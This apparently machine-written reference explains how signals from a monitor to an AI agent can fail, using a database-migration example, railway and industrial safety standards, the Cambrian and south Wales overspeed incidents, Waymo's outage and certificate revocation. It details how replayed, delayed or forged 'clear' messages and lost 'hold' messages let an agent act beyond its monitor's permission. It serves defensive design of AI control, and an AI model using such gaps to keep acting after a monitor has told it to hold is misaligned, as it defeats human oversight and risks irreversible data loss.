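# Old permissions as channel failures: why a replayed or late "all clear" is more dangerous than a lost message

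## Monitors, agents and the ways a message can go wrong

An automated system often has one component that acts and another that watches. Railway signalling equipment reports whether the track ahead of a train is free, and a factory sensor reports whether somebody is within reach of a robot arm. Designers can arrange an AI system in the same way. The *agent* is the AI system that acts, usually a language model with software tools for running commands or changing files. The *monitor* is a separate component that observes conditions and signals the agent whether to proceed. The monitor's signals travel over a *channel*, which may be a network link, a message queue, a shared file or several of these in a row.

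The channel between a monitor and an agent can lose a message, deliver it twice, deliver it late or deliver it out of order. One argument is that if the agent stops whenever it hears nothing, a lost message only causes a delay, and the failures that remain dangerous are those that keep an outdated permission in force, such as an "all clear" that arrives a second time after conditions have changed. Whether this argument holds depends on what kind of message is affected and on what the agent does in the meantime.

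A *permissive message*, such as "all clear", expands what the agent may do, and a *restrictive message*, such as "hold", reduces it. The *default* is what the agent may do when it has no valid message. A *stale permission* is one still in force after the conditions that justified it have changed.

The signals discussed here are also *advisory*. Designers expect the agent, or the software around it, to heed a "hold", but the signal does not physically block the action the way a fuse cuts off current. If the agent misses the "hold", misreads it or relies on an older message that permits the action, the action goes ahead.

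### A database migration with a monitor

Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records into a new database layout. The agent rewrites the records in batches of a few thousand. A bad batch can destroy data, which the company can then recover only from a backup. So the company also runs a monitor, a small program that checks once a minute whether the backup is complete and readable. The monitor sends "clear" if it is and "hold" if it isn't.

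In the simplest version, the monitor sends a message only when the state of the backup changes, and the last message the agent received stays in force until another replaces it. The agent's software looks up that message before each batch. If it finds none, the agent waits by default. The database has no connection to the monitor and executes any batch the agent submits, so the monitor's signals are advisory.

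The monitor sends "clear" at 14:00, and the agent begins. At 14:20 the backup disk fills up, leaving the newest copy incomplete, and the monitor sends "hold". An engineer frees some space, the backup finishes, and at 14:50 the monitor sends "clear" again. Over a perfect channel, the agent works for twenty minutes, waits for thirty and resumes.

### The standard list of message errors

Engineers who send safety signals over networks have long worked from a short list of ways a message can go wrong. The railway version is in EN 50159, the European standard for safety-related communication in railway signalling, and the industrial version is in IEC 61784-3, an international standard for safety messages on factory networks. The OPC Foundation, the industry body behind OPC UA, a widely used protocol for exchanging data between machines, based its OPC UA Safety specification on IEC 61784-3.

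The railway list of seven basic message errors condenses a much longer list of causes. The January 2025 draft of the revised standard, reproduced on the catalogue page iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026), names seventeen accidental causes, among them broken wires, misaligned antennas, human error and magnetic storms. It adds five deliberate ones, such as wire-tapping and sending unauthorised messages. The draft can reduce all of these to seven errors because the receiver can detect only their effects on messages. For example, a cut cable and an overloaded router can both result in a missing message.

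For the industrial list, OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* gives eight errors from the 2021 edition of IEC 61784-3. Seven match the railway errors under slightly different names, and the eighth is "addressing", in which a message goes to the wrong recipient. In the migration the errors could look like this:

| EN 50159 | IEC 61784-3 | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Corruption | Interference damages the 14:20 "hold", and the agent receives garbled text or, with very bad luck, a "clear". |
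| Repetition | Unintended repetition | The queue delivers the 14:00 "clear" a second time at 14:25. |
| Deletion | Loss | The queue drops the 14:50 "clear", and the agent hears nothing more after "hold". |
| Insertion | Insertion | A test copy of the monitor, which watches a practice database, writes an extra "clear" into the live queue. |
| Re-sequencing | Incorrect sequence | The 14:20 "hold" overtakes the 14:00 "clear", so that the agent reads "clear" last. |
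| Delay | Unacceptable delay | The 14:20 "hold" sits in a congested network and arrives at 14:35. |
| Masquerade | Masquerade | An intruder writes a "clear" and makes it look like one of the monitor's own. |
| (not listed) | Addressing | The network hands this agent a "clear" that another monitor sent to another agent. |

The railway draft defines repetition only by its result, which is that the receiver gets a single message more than once. This can happen when a queue resends a message the agent has not confirmed, or when an intruder records the 14:00 "clear" and plays it back. Either event is usually called a *replay*, meaning a second delivery, accidental or deliberate, of a message that was genuine when first sent. A replayed "clear" originally came from the monitor, and its content is unchanged.

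Masquerade has a less settled meaning. In the railway draft, it is always a false message deliberately designed to look authentic. In *Safety of Digital Communications in Machines*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Alanen, Hietikko and Malm (2004) defined it as a mix-up between safety-related messages and ordinary ones, which can happen without an attacker. OPC UA Safety is closer to the Finnish definition. Its measures against masquerade include a checksum and a set of identifiers, neither of which would stop a forger who knew the format. The OPC Foundation also puts security out of the specification's scope and assumes that the underlying layers provide it. A designer who relies on the specification's measures against masquerade has therefore dealt with accidents but still needs to consider the intruder listed in the table.

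Alanen and colleagues added three errors for machine control: messages that come too early, messages with excessive jitter (irregular gaps between them) and inconsistency, where two receivers end up with different views of the same data. Inconsistency could well matter for an AI agent. If the agent splits the migration among four parallel workers and the 14:20 "hold" reaches only three of them, the fourth goes on rewriting records. One can treat this as an ordinary loss on one of four channels, which is probably why the railway list omits inconsistency, but a designer who thinks of the agent as a single receiver may overlook it.

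Alanen and colleagues also asked whether wireless links bring new kinds of error, and concluded that only the probabilities change. By the same logic, it is reasonable to borrow the list for a cloud message queue, although neither standard was written particularly for that technology. One cannot borrow estimates of how often each error occurs, however. The railway draft gives no probabilities and leaves them to each project's hazard analysis.

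### The 2026 edition of EN 50159

NEK (2026), the Norwegian electrotechnical standards body, lists its national version of the revised railway standard as published, with the edition dated July 2026. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists its version as valid from 1 September 2026. The revised standard replaces the 2010 edition and a 2020 amendment.

The list of errors seems not to have changed. The international railway standard IEC 62280 (IEC, 2014), which is based on EN 50159, has the same seven errors as the January 2025 draft. The Finnish report of 2004 lists the same seven, taken from a still earlier edition. The committee could have altered the list between the draft and the final text, but this is unlikely because the list has stood for two decades.

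The draft does change some of the vocabulary, and it leaves more to cybersecurity standards. IEC 62280 called the seven errors "threats". The draft calls them "basic message errors" and uses "threat" in the cybersecurity sense, meaning a circumstance or event that could harm a system, for instance through unauthorised access. IEC 62280 also covered deliberate attacks by message. The draft keeps masquerade on the list but refers readers to separate cybersecurity standards for the specific requirements on networks that an intruder might reach.

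### Why the two ends do the checking

Neither standard requires the network to be safe. The railway draft describes the transmission system as "not trusted, or not fully trusted" from the safety point of view, wording that IEC 62280 had already used. Industrial engineers call the same idea the *black channel*, and treat everything between the two ends as a box whose inside they need not know. IEC (2024) describes IEC 61784-3 as based on this approach, and an earlier version of the OPC Foundation's specification explicitly placed no functional safety requirements on the network, its nodes or the communication software.

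This is partly because the designer often has no control over the network. The railway draft sorts transmission systems into three categories. Category 1 is a closed system in which the designer knows every piece of equipment, the system's characteristics stay fixed for its whole life, and the risk of unauthorised access is negligible. Categories 2 and 3 are open systems, and that risk is negligible only in Category 2. According to the draft, a railway may rent its transmission from a telecommunications company whose contractual responsibility for performance is limited, and any storage of data inside the network can delay messages or change their order.

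Our migration does no better on these criteria. If the company rents its message queue from a cloud provider, it does not know who else uses the equipment or what route a message takes, and a queue always stores messages. That puts the channel in Category 2 at best, and in Category 3 if unauthorised access is reasonably foreseeable.

Proving that equipment is safe enough to carry safety messages is slow and expensive, and a network contains a lot of equipment that changes often. If the endpoints can detect every relevant error, engineers need to prove only the endpoints safe. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.4 Safety communication layer structure*, this principle confines the assessment to the safe transmission functions, and the standard transmission system needs no further safety assessment. Trains, machines and office software can then share one ordinary network.

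The receiver does most of the checking because the sender cannot observe what arrives. In OPC UA Safety, the sender detects no communication errors. It attaches extra data to each message, and the receiver uses those data, its own clock and its record of earlier messages to decide whether to accept the message. In the migration, the monitor would attach the data, and the agent's software would run the checks before accepting a "clear".

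When a check fails, the receiver in OPC UA Safety discards the message. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on real values and delivers fail-safe substitute values, which the specification sets to binary 0. In any system that copies this design, 0 has to mean "hold", because otherwise the receiver would output permission when the network was failing.

A receiver that discards every message it detects as bad turns those errors into losses, so a garbled or forged "clear" that its checks catch has the same effect as a lost one. The more errors the receiver catches, the more it matters what the agent does by default when it has no valid message.

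The principle requires trustworthy endpoints, because the engineers do not trust the network. OPC UA Safety is for safety devices only, and their designers have to follow IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The software around an AI agent has rarely had to meet a comparable standard. Checks on messages also cannot correct a monitor that is wrong. If the monitor reports that a backup is healthy because its own test is faulty, the "clear" is false even though the message is genuine, intact and prompt. The railway standard leaves faults in the equipment at either end to a companion standard, EN 50129, and states that it gives no protection against misuse by authorised sources.

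The remaining errors occur in the channel itself. The railway draft's definition of message errors covers both those that can lead to danger and those that only reduce availability, the share of time in which the system can do its work. The same error can do either. When the queue drops the 14:50 "clear", the agent sits idle beside a healthy backup and the company loses part of an afternoon. When the network delays the 14:20 "hold" by 15 minutes, the agent keeps rewriting customer records that nobody could restore. Judging how much harm an error can do therefore requires checking whether it can leave the agent with more freedom than it should have, as the name of the error is not enough to tell.

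## The argument that outdated permission is the common danger

A short argument predicts which errors leave the agent with too much freedom. It has four premises:

1. The agent acts on the messages it has accepted.
2. Without a valid permission, the agent holds.
3. Holding is safe.
4. Conditions can change after the monitor has sent a permission.

If the channel loses a message, the agent holds (premise 2) and holding does no harm (premise 3), so only work is lost. If the channel repeats, delays or reorders a permissive message, conditions may have changed since the monitor sent it (premise 4), but the agent acts on it anyway (premise 1). On this argument, the dangerous errors are those that keep an outdated permission in force.

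Premise 1 is true of the database migration almost by construction, since the agent has no way of testing the backup itself.

Premise 4 is hard to dispute for any agent that works for more than a few seconds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report, has another agent review it and sends it to a named recipient. If somebody withdraws approval while the report waits in an outgoing queue, the assistant no longer has authority to send it. A second agent that has taken over part of a task can also carry on after the first has changed its plan.

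Premises 2 and 3 are less certain. Some designs satisfy premise 2 only until the first message arrives, and stopping can itself cause harm.

### Three designs

Whether an agent holds without a valid permission depends on how long a permission stays valid. The company could build its migration in three ways.

In design A, the simple version described earlier, the last message stands until another replaces it. In design B, the agent may act unless the monitor has told it to hold, and a later "clear" lifts the hold. In design C, the agent may act only under a permission with an absolute expiry time, such as "clear until 10:00:30". While the backup is healthy, the monitor keeps sending new permissions with later expiry times. When the backup fails, the monitor stops sending them and sends a "hold", which tells the agent to drop any permission it still has.

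The table shows what each error does if the rest of the system works. The first two rows cover a channel that fails completely.

| What goes wrong | A: last message stands | B: act unless told to hold | C: permissions expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is dead from the start | The agent waits. | Dangerous: the agent works unsupervised. | The agent waits. |
| The channel dies after a "clear" | Dangerous: the "clear" stands indefinitely. | Dangerous: the agent works unsupervised. | The agent stops at the expiry time. |
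| "Clear" lost | The agent waits for another "clear". | An earlier "hold" stays in force. | The agent waits for the next permission once its current one runs out. |
| "Clear" duplicated | Dangerous if a "hold" came in between, because the copy replaces it. | Dangerous if a "hold" came in between, because the copy lifts it. | The expiry time stays the same. After a "hold", the copy can restart the agent until then. |
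| "Clear" delayed | The agent starts late, perhaps after conditions have changed. | The agent resumes late, perhaps after conditions have changed. | The agent starts late, or not at all if the permission has expired. |
| "Clear" arrives after a later "hold" | Dangerous: the agent resumes, with no time limit. | Dangerous: the agent resumes, with no time limit. | The agent can resume, but only until the expiry time. |
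| "Hold" lost | Dangerous: the old "clear" stays in force. | Dangerous: nothing stops the agent. | The agent works until the expiry time. |
| "Hold" duplicated | If a "clear" came in between, the agent stops needlessly. | If a "clear" came in between, the agent stops needlessly. | If a "clear" came in between, the agent stops until the next permission. |
| "Hold" delayed | Dangerous until the "hold" arrives. | Dangerous until the "hold" arrives. | Dangerous until the "hold" arrives or the permission expires. |
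| "Hold" arrives after a later "clear" | The agent stops needlessly. | The agent stops needlessly. | The agent stops until the next permission. |

An agent starts by waiting in design A and by working in design B, but the two designs behave identically once it has accepted its first "clear". From then on, the agent in design A also treats silence as permission to carry on. A designer who sets the default to "hold" but leaves permissions open-ended has satisfied premise 2 only for an agent that has not yet received any message.

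The argument claims that a lost message results only in lost work, and that the danger is an outdated permission. In design A, the first claim is false because a lost "hold" leaves the agent running, but the second is still true. In design B, the agent may never have received a permission, but its default works like a permission that nobody reviews.

Errors that add or prolong a "hold" only delay the agent, but the delay can be long. If an old "hold" arrives after a "clear" in design A and the backup then stays healthy for a week, the monitor sends no new message because nothing has changed, and the agent could sit idle for the whole week.

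### One timeline, two failures

Suppose the monitor in design A numbers its messages and watches the backup continuously:

- At 10:00:00 it sends "clear" no. 41, and the agent starts work.
- At 10:00:20 the backup fails.
- At 10:00:21 the monitor sends "hold" no. 42.
- At 10:00:25 the queue delivers "clear" no. 41 a second time.

If the "hold" arrives promptly, the agent stops for four seconds. The copy of no. 41 then becomes the last message received, so the agent resumes. The monitor has already reported the failure and has nothing more to send until somebody repairs the backup, so the agent may go on for hours.

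Now suppose that the queue loses "hold" no. 42 and never redelivers no. 41. This time the agent doesn't stop at all. By 10:00:26, though, it is in the same position as in the first case, with "clear" no. 41 as its last message, a broken backup, and no correction on its way. The redelivered message and the lost one therefore leave the agent with the same stale permission.

In the first case, the agent has already seen no. 42, so it could refuse no. 41 for being older. In the second, it has never seen no. 42, so it can't tell from the numbers that no. 41 is out of date. An expiry time covers both cases. If the monitor had marked no. 41 as valid until 10:00:30, the agent would have stopped by then whether or not the "hold" had arrived.

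A similar danger arises in web security, where a website proves its identity with a certificate that the issuer can later revoke. A program connecting to the site can ask whether this has happened. RFC Editor's *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, an internet standard for such queries, describes how an old "good" answer could deceive the program even though a newer "revoked" answer exists. The standard therefore requires each answer to include the time when newer information will be available. The program must reject an answer without this time and treat an answer as stale once the time has passed, perhaps with a small allowance for clock differences.

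### Why losing a permission cannot add freedom

The following derivation is this reference's own. It makes the claim about lost messages precise and shows what the claim depends on.

Treat a permission *p* as a set of actions *S*(*p*) together with an absolute expiry time *e*(*p*). The monitor writes both into the message. Let *R*(*t*) be the set of permissions that have reached the agent by time *t*. The set of actions open to the agent at that moment is the union of the permissions that have not expired:

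*A*(*t*) = ⋃ { *S*(*p*) : *p* ∈ *R*(*t*) and *t* < *e*(*p*) }

In words, the agent may take an action if at least one permission it has received covers the action and is still valid. The four errors then have the following effects:

- Loss removes a permission from *R*(*t*). A union of fewer sets cannot be larger, so *A*(*t*) shrinks or stays the same.
- Duplication has no effect, because adding *p* to a set that already contains *p* leaves the set unchanged.
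- Reordering has no effect once the messages have arrived, because a union does not depend on the order of its members.
- Delay keeps a permission out of *R*(*t*) for a while, like a temporary loss. A permission that arrives after *e*(*p*) adds nothing.

Let *I*(*t*) be the union of all unexpired permissions that the monitor has sent. Then *A*(*t*) ⊆ *I*(*t*) at every moment, under any combination of these four errors, so the errors can withhold permissions that the monitor granted but cannot add new ones.

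The argument assumes that the agent accepts no forged or corrupted permissions, since these could contain actions the monitor never allowed. It also assumes that the agent's clock is reasonably accurate. The certificate standard notes that a program can accept expired answers if its clock is slow, or reject fresh ones if its clock is fast.

The third condition is that no message takes permissions away. A "hold" violates this condition if the agent drops its permissions on receiving it, because the agent then has more freedom when the "hold" is lost than when it arrives. Losing a separate speed limit has the same effect on a train that already has permission to move, as happened on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017. The upper limit *I*(*t*) still applies, because a "hold" can only remove actions from the set. In design C a "hold" is useful for stopping the agent early, but the designer should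 assume that it may never arrive.

Mathematicians call a rule *monotonic* if adding to its inputs can never reduce its output. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze et al., 1999) describes software with this property. KeyNote checks whether a set of signed credentials authorises a request. Adding a credential can never make the answer less favourable, and leaving one out can only cause KeyNote to refuse a legitimate request. KeyNote has no revocation service of its own, but whoever writes a credential can include a date test so that it expires. Like the monitor, KeyNote is only advisory, and Blaze et al. point out that an application can ignore its answers.

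The result also depends on who sets the expiry time. Suppose "clear" no. 41 is marked "valid for 30 seconds", and the agent starts counting when the message arrives. The first copy arrives at 10:00:00 and expires at 10:00:30. A duplicate arrives at 10:00:25 and extends the permission to 10:00:55. A queue that redelivered the message every 20 seconds would let the agent continue indefinitely, and a copy delayed in the network for an hour would still be valid for 30 seconds after it arrived.

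If the agent counts from receipt, *e*(*p*) in the notation above depends on when the message arrives. Two deliveries of one message then count as two different permissions, so the union can grow. Losing a message still cannot enlarge the union, but the results for duplication and delay no longer hold. Counting from receipt is still tempting because the agent's clock doesn't have to agree with the monitor's.

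### What remains dangerous with an expiry time

Design C still allows an outdated permission to do some damage. If "clear" no. 41 is valid until 10:00:30 and the channel loses the "hold", the agent keeps working for ten seconds after the backup has failed. Its permission is genuine and has not expired, but the backup that justified it is no longer working. In the worst case, the backup fails just after the monitor sends the permission, and the agent works without a backup for almost the full 30 seconds. A batch that starts at 10:00:29 may also keep rewriting records after the permission expires.

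Shorter permissions narrow this window but need more frequent messages, and the right balance depends on the system. The window can be long for certificates, and the certificate standard gives an example of an answer valid for 48 hours. If the issuer revoked the certificate after one hour, an attacker could replay the old "good" answer for another 47 hours, unless the program had another way to check that the answer was new.

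*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes permissions much like those in design C. Each authorisation is tied to one agent, one action and one resource, and expires after a set period. It also carries version numbers, which let the component that enforces the policy refuse it before it expires, for example after the target of the action has changed. The enforcing component has to learn of the change first, so it still needs timely information.

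The derivation covers only messages from the monitor to the agent. Losing other messages can cause an action to happen twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) reports 10,152 test runs in which language-model agents met lost acknowledgements, timeouts and similar faults. Overall, the agents proposed an equivalent action again at a rate of 39.8%, rising to 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement and 46.0% after a timeout. Refusing only reused tokens did not solve the problem, because the system issued a fresh token each time an agent asked to repeat the action.

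The same thing could happen in the migration. The database finishes a batch, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent submits the batch again under a valid "clear". If the batch converts amounts from one currency to another, the database converts them twice. The lost confirmation has then led to wrong data, not just wasted work, even though no permission was out of date. The claim that losses are harmless therefore has to be limited to lost permissions from the monitor.

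### When stopping does harm

The derivation shows only that a lost permission leaves the agent with the same actions or fewer. The conclusion that this is safe also depends on premise 3.

Suppose the migration agent locks each batch of customer records while it rewrites them, so that nobody else can change them. If its permission runs out partway through a batch and it stops, the locks remain. Those customers cannot place orders, and the website may read accounts that are partly in the old layout and partly in the new one. Continuing without a backup would be dangerous, but stopping also does more harm the longer the agent waits.

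Railways are a natural test of premise 3, because stopping is their standard response to uncertainty. For the UK government and railway industry, Bloomfield, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the specifications of the European Railway Traffic Management System in *How secure is ERTMS?* (2012). They concentrated on the version that Britain was considering, in which a control centre radios each train a *movement authority*, which sets how far and how fast it may go. An onboard computer applies the brakes if the train exceeds these limits.

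The reviewers summed up the system's philosophy as "if in doubt, stop the train". They found that this made it relatively easy for an attacker to stop trains, while causing an accident was "more difficult but not impossible". A missing message is sometimes enough to stop a train. The movement authority specifies where the train should detect certain *balises*, devices in the track that report its location, and the train halts if it misses one. Most such attacks would be local, because the attacker would need access to the track, but an attack on the radio network could stop trains over a large area.

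An attacker could also choose where a train stopped, such as in a tunnel. Bloomfield and colleagues classed an indefinite stop there as a cause of discomfort and dissatisfaction. They were more worried about an emergency stop followed by an uncontrolled evacuation, with passengers climbing down onto the track, which they listed as a situation that could kill people.

All seven attack scenarios the team devised could deny service, and four could also cause deaths. The public version of the review leaves out the details for security reasons, so it is unclear how many of those four involve halting a train rather than letting one move when it shouldn't. The team worked from written specifications and did not estimate how likely the attacks were to succeed. The review supports the point that stopping can be a hazard, but does not measure how often that happens.

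In a later study, *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective*, Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues (2016) worked backwards from two outcomes, "unsafe movements" and "no movement when it is safe to proceed", to their possible causes. Among the causes, they distinguished blocking a message from changing or inserting one.

They regarded an unsafe movement as worse than a disrupted service. In the worst case, an unsafe movement could kill 100 people or more. An attack on the timetable or the traffic management system might disrupt service for a day or two if operators could restore their systems quickly, although repeated attacks could make the disruption worse. So a weaker form of premise 3 seems right for trains, namely that stopping is usually much less harmful than moving without a valid authority.

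An attacker can stop an agent more easily than misuse it. To make an agent in design C do something the monitor has not allowed, the attacker needs a forged permission or one that has not yet expired. To stop the agent, the attacker only needs to flood the queue or cut the link until the current permission runs out, without forging any message, even an emergency stop. Stricter checks on permissions don't prevent this, because a blocked permission never reaches them.

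Waiting for permission can also cause trouble without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly one-third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

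According to Waymo, the confirmations were late rather than wrong. In the table, a late "clear" mainly delays the agent. The cars waited in traffic lanes, so they delayed other road users too. One car requesting confirmation at a broken traffic light is probably manageable, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at once. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

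It is unclear how much of the congestion the waiting cars caused. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, and published no figures on how many cars waited or for how long. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) put more of the blame on the company, reporting that its taxis had frozen and caused traffic jams. In both accounts, cars that stopped out of caution made things worse for other people.

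Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. An update would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions "more decisively". This may well be the right decision if the cars handle dark signals as safely as Waymo believes. It also shows how the disruption caused by waiting can push a company to let its machines act with less confirmation, which weakens premise 2 to repair premise 3.

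### A safe state instead of a bare halt

During the outage, Waymo also paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb is much less of an obstacle than one stopped in the middle of a junction. This suggests a better version of premise 3, in which an agent without a valid permission moves to a state that its designers chose in advance because it is safe under the conditions the monitor watches for.

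In the migration, the agent could undo the unfinished batch, release its locks and then wait. Many databases make undoing a batch easy by letting a program group its changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. The company would also have to make sure the website could read both layouts until the migration was complete.

The agent must be able to take these steps without a new permission, since the next one may never arrive. In the derivation's notation, the designers add a fixed set of fallback actions *F*, so the agent may do anything in *F* ∪ *A*(*t*) and keeps *F* however many messages the channel loses.

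This reintroduces a small piece of design B, because *F* is a permission that never expires. The designers therefore have to check that every action in *F* is safe even when the backup has failed. Undoing an unfinished transaction should be safe, because the database keeps its own record of how to reverse the changes, but finishing the remaining batches would not be.

Some systems have no obvious fallback of this kind. A train stuck in a tunnel would be better off at the next station, but it cannot drive there without the movement authority that would have confirmed the track ahead was free. In 2016, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that operators could reduce the impact of a cyber attack by switching to a fallback mechanism, but how well this works depends on the resilience designers have built into the railway.

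Anyone who can block the channel can also trigger the fallback repeatedly. If the migration agent had to undo the whole job each time it lost contact, an attacker could keep it from ever finishing by cutting the link for a minute every hour. If the agent instead works in small batches and records which ones are complete, it loses only one batch and the time it spends waiting at each interruption.

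## When losing a restrictive message is the dangerous failure

In design B, where the agent may act unless told to hold, the message that must not get lost is the restrictive one.

Few engineers would build a whole railway this way, but the pattern can appear as an exception inside a more cautious system. A train may not move without authority, but once it has authority it may run at the normal line speed unless a lower limit is imposed. A browser requires a website to have a certificate, but it accepts any unexpired certificate unless it receives notice that the issuer has revoked it. If these restrictive messages are lost, the train may run too fast and the browser may accept a revoked certificate.

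### The Cambrian Coast line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used a pilot installation of the European signalling system since 2011. A computer called the *radio block centre*, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends the trains their movement authorities, and each driver sees the maximum permitted speed on a screen.

In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force on the coast section, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Signallers entered such restrictions at a terminal connected to a separate *restrictions server*, which passed them to the radio block centre. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happened next.

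Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train's equipment requested part of its old movement authority that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do in such conflicts. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. During the restart it issued no movement authorities, so the three trains still running had to wait. At about 23:19 staff authorised normal working, and the trains finished their journeys.

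The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but a restart erased the temporary ones. The restrictions server was supposed to send those again. This time it sent none, so the radio block centre operated as if there were no temporary restrictions. The signallers' terminal still showed all seven temporary restrictions as loaded.

Passenger services began at 07:17 the next morning. The drivers of the first three trains over the affected line reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02, a fourth train passed between Barmouth and Llanaber at approximately 80 km/h, where the limit should have been 30 km/h to protect users of a level crossing. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen.

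Several more restarts failed to restore the restrictions. Staff eventually deleted the server's stored data, entered all the restrictions by hand and sent out a test train to confirm that they appeared on the driver's screen. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

After the restart, three trains stood still for a few minutes because they had no movement authorities, but the speed restrictions were also missing, so trains could run too fast for nearly eleven hours before anyone noticed.

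### One failure behind both the upload and the check

The designers knew the restrictions server was not reliable enough on its own. Railway standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and speed supervision had to meet level 4, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The server met only level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, therefore required signallers to compare the restrictions on their terminal with a printed list after every restart, before they clicked a button to let trains run again.

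The terminal got its information through the same server, which ran three small programs, or *threads*. One exchanged data with the radio block centre, another exchanged data with the terminal, and the third, the Operation thread, carried data between the other two. The Operation thread supplied the restrictions for upload. It also compared the radio block centre's reports with what the signallers had entered, and passed the result to the terminal. When the Operation thread stopped, both the upload and the check failed.

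Nothing on the terminal revealed this. The two communicating threads confirmed every half second that their links were working. A failed link would have set off an alarm, but no alarm covered the Operation thread. The server sent restriction data to the terminal only when something changed. The stopped thread reported no changes, so the terminal kept displaying the restrictions from before the restart, each marked with a green flag. The server's consistency check should have kept the signallers' button locked, but it failed too.

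The terminal therefore followed design A, in which the last message stands until another replaces it. The trains lost a restrictive message, but the signallers let them run because of an outdated report that all was well. The original argument is wrong about the lost message but right about the outdated report.

The one visible clue was how the flags came back after a restart. Normally they turned red, disappeared and came back one by one, but with the Operation thread stopped, they all came back at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this.

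RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. It could not be certain, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event logs while restoring the service. Engineers reproduced the symptoms by stopping the thread on a laboratory replica, and no other failure they tried produced them. The weakness in the design did not depend on what stopped the thread.

According to RAIB, either a separate path for the reports from the radio block centre to the terminal or monitoring of the Operation thread would have prevented the loss. A French high-speed line with similar equipment had avoided the problem by accident. Its track maintenance staff managed the temporary restrictions, and it would have been awkward for signallers to call on them after every restart, so the radio block centre there stored the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo STS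 could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking.

### South Wales, January 2025

A restriction can also get lost in an email inbox. On 26 January 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, imposed 50 mph limits for the next day on two stretches of line in south Wales because it expected high winds. These *blanket speed restrictions* have no signs beside the track. According to RAIB's *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025), eight trains exceeded the limits, one of them at 92 mph. All eight stayed within the normal speed for the line, and RAIB knew of no harm.

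Network Rail's control room emailed the notices to the train companies and to the managers who supervise the signallers. The three train companies involved acknowledged the email, as required, and posted the notices in the glass-fronted cases that drivers check when they start work. Network Rail's own staff did not have to acknowledge the email, and the managers overlooked it in a shared inbox. The signallers therefore knew nothing of the limits and set up no automatic radio reminders for the drivers. National procedure required these reminders, although the signallers said their control centre rarely used them.

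The companies' acknowledgements showed only that they had received the notices. One driver had not seen the notice, another had looked in the case without taking the notice in, and an instructor had forgotten about it while teaching a colleague the route. An acknowledgement is useful evidence only if it comes from whoever has to obey the message.

One driver had read and understood the notice, but the weather did not seem too severe, so at 13:14 the driver asked a signaller whether the limit still applied. The signaller had no record of it and said it was not in place, and the train went through at 88 mph. Two other drivers asked and got the same answer, though it is not known whether they then exceeded the limit. The missing message led a signaller to cancel a restriction that had reached the driver correctly.

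Around 13:35, a control room manager asked the signallers' supervisor why trains were ignoring the limits. About half an hour later, two more trains broke the Newport limit, at 88 and 90 mph. Even after learning of the restrictions, the signalling staff did not consider using the radio reminders.

### What a browser does when nobody answers

Website certificates have the same problem on a much larger scale. An issuer may revoke a certificate early, for instance because somebody has stolen the private key the website uses to prove its identity. Browsers traditionally found out by querying the issuer. If no answer comes, the browser can reject the certificate (*hard-fail*) or accept it (*soft-fail*).

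ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, explains why browsers all chose soft-fail. Issuers' servers were sometimes unreachable. Until a guest logs in, hotel networks often block most traffic, including the query needed to check the login page's own certificate. With hard-fail, an attacker could also have taken many websites offline by flooding one issuer's server. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported around 2015 that queries timed out about 15% of the time, so rejecting a certificate after every timeout would have made the web very unreliable.

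But soft-fail defeats the check. Langley's earlier ImperialViolet post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the victim and the website, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. An attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation query too. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the revoked certificate.

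A channel's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to its safety. If 1% of queries failed at random, the browser would still catch 99% of revoked certificates. But an attacker makes the query fail exactly when the answer would have been "revoked".

Langley pointed out an exception for signed software. An attacker who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key may not control the victim's network, so the revocation query will probably get through. Soft-fail can therefore be worthwhile if the attacker who would benefit from a missing reply cannot block it.

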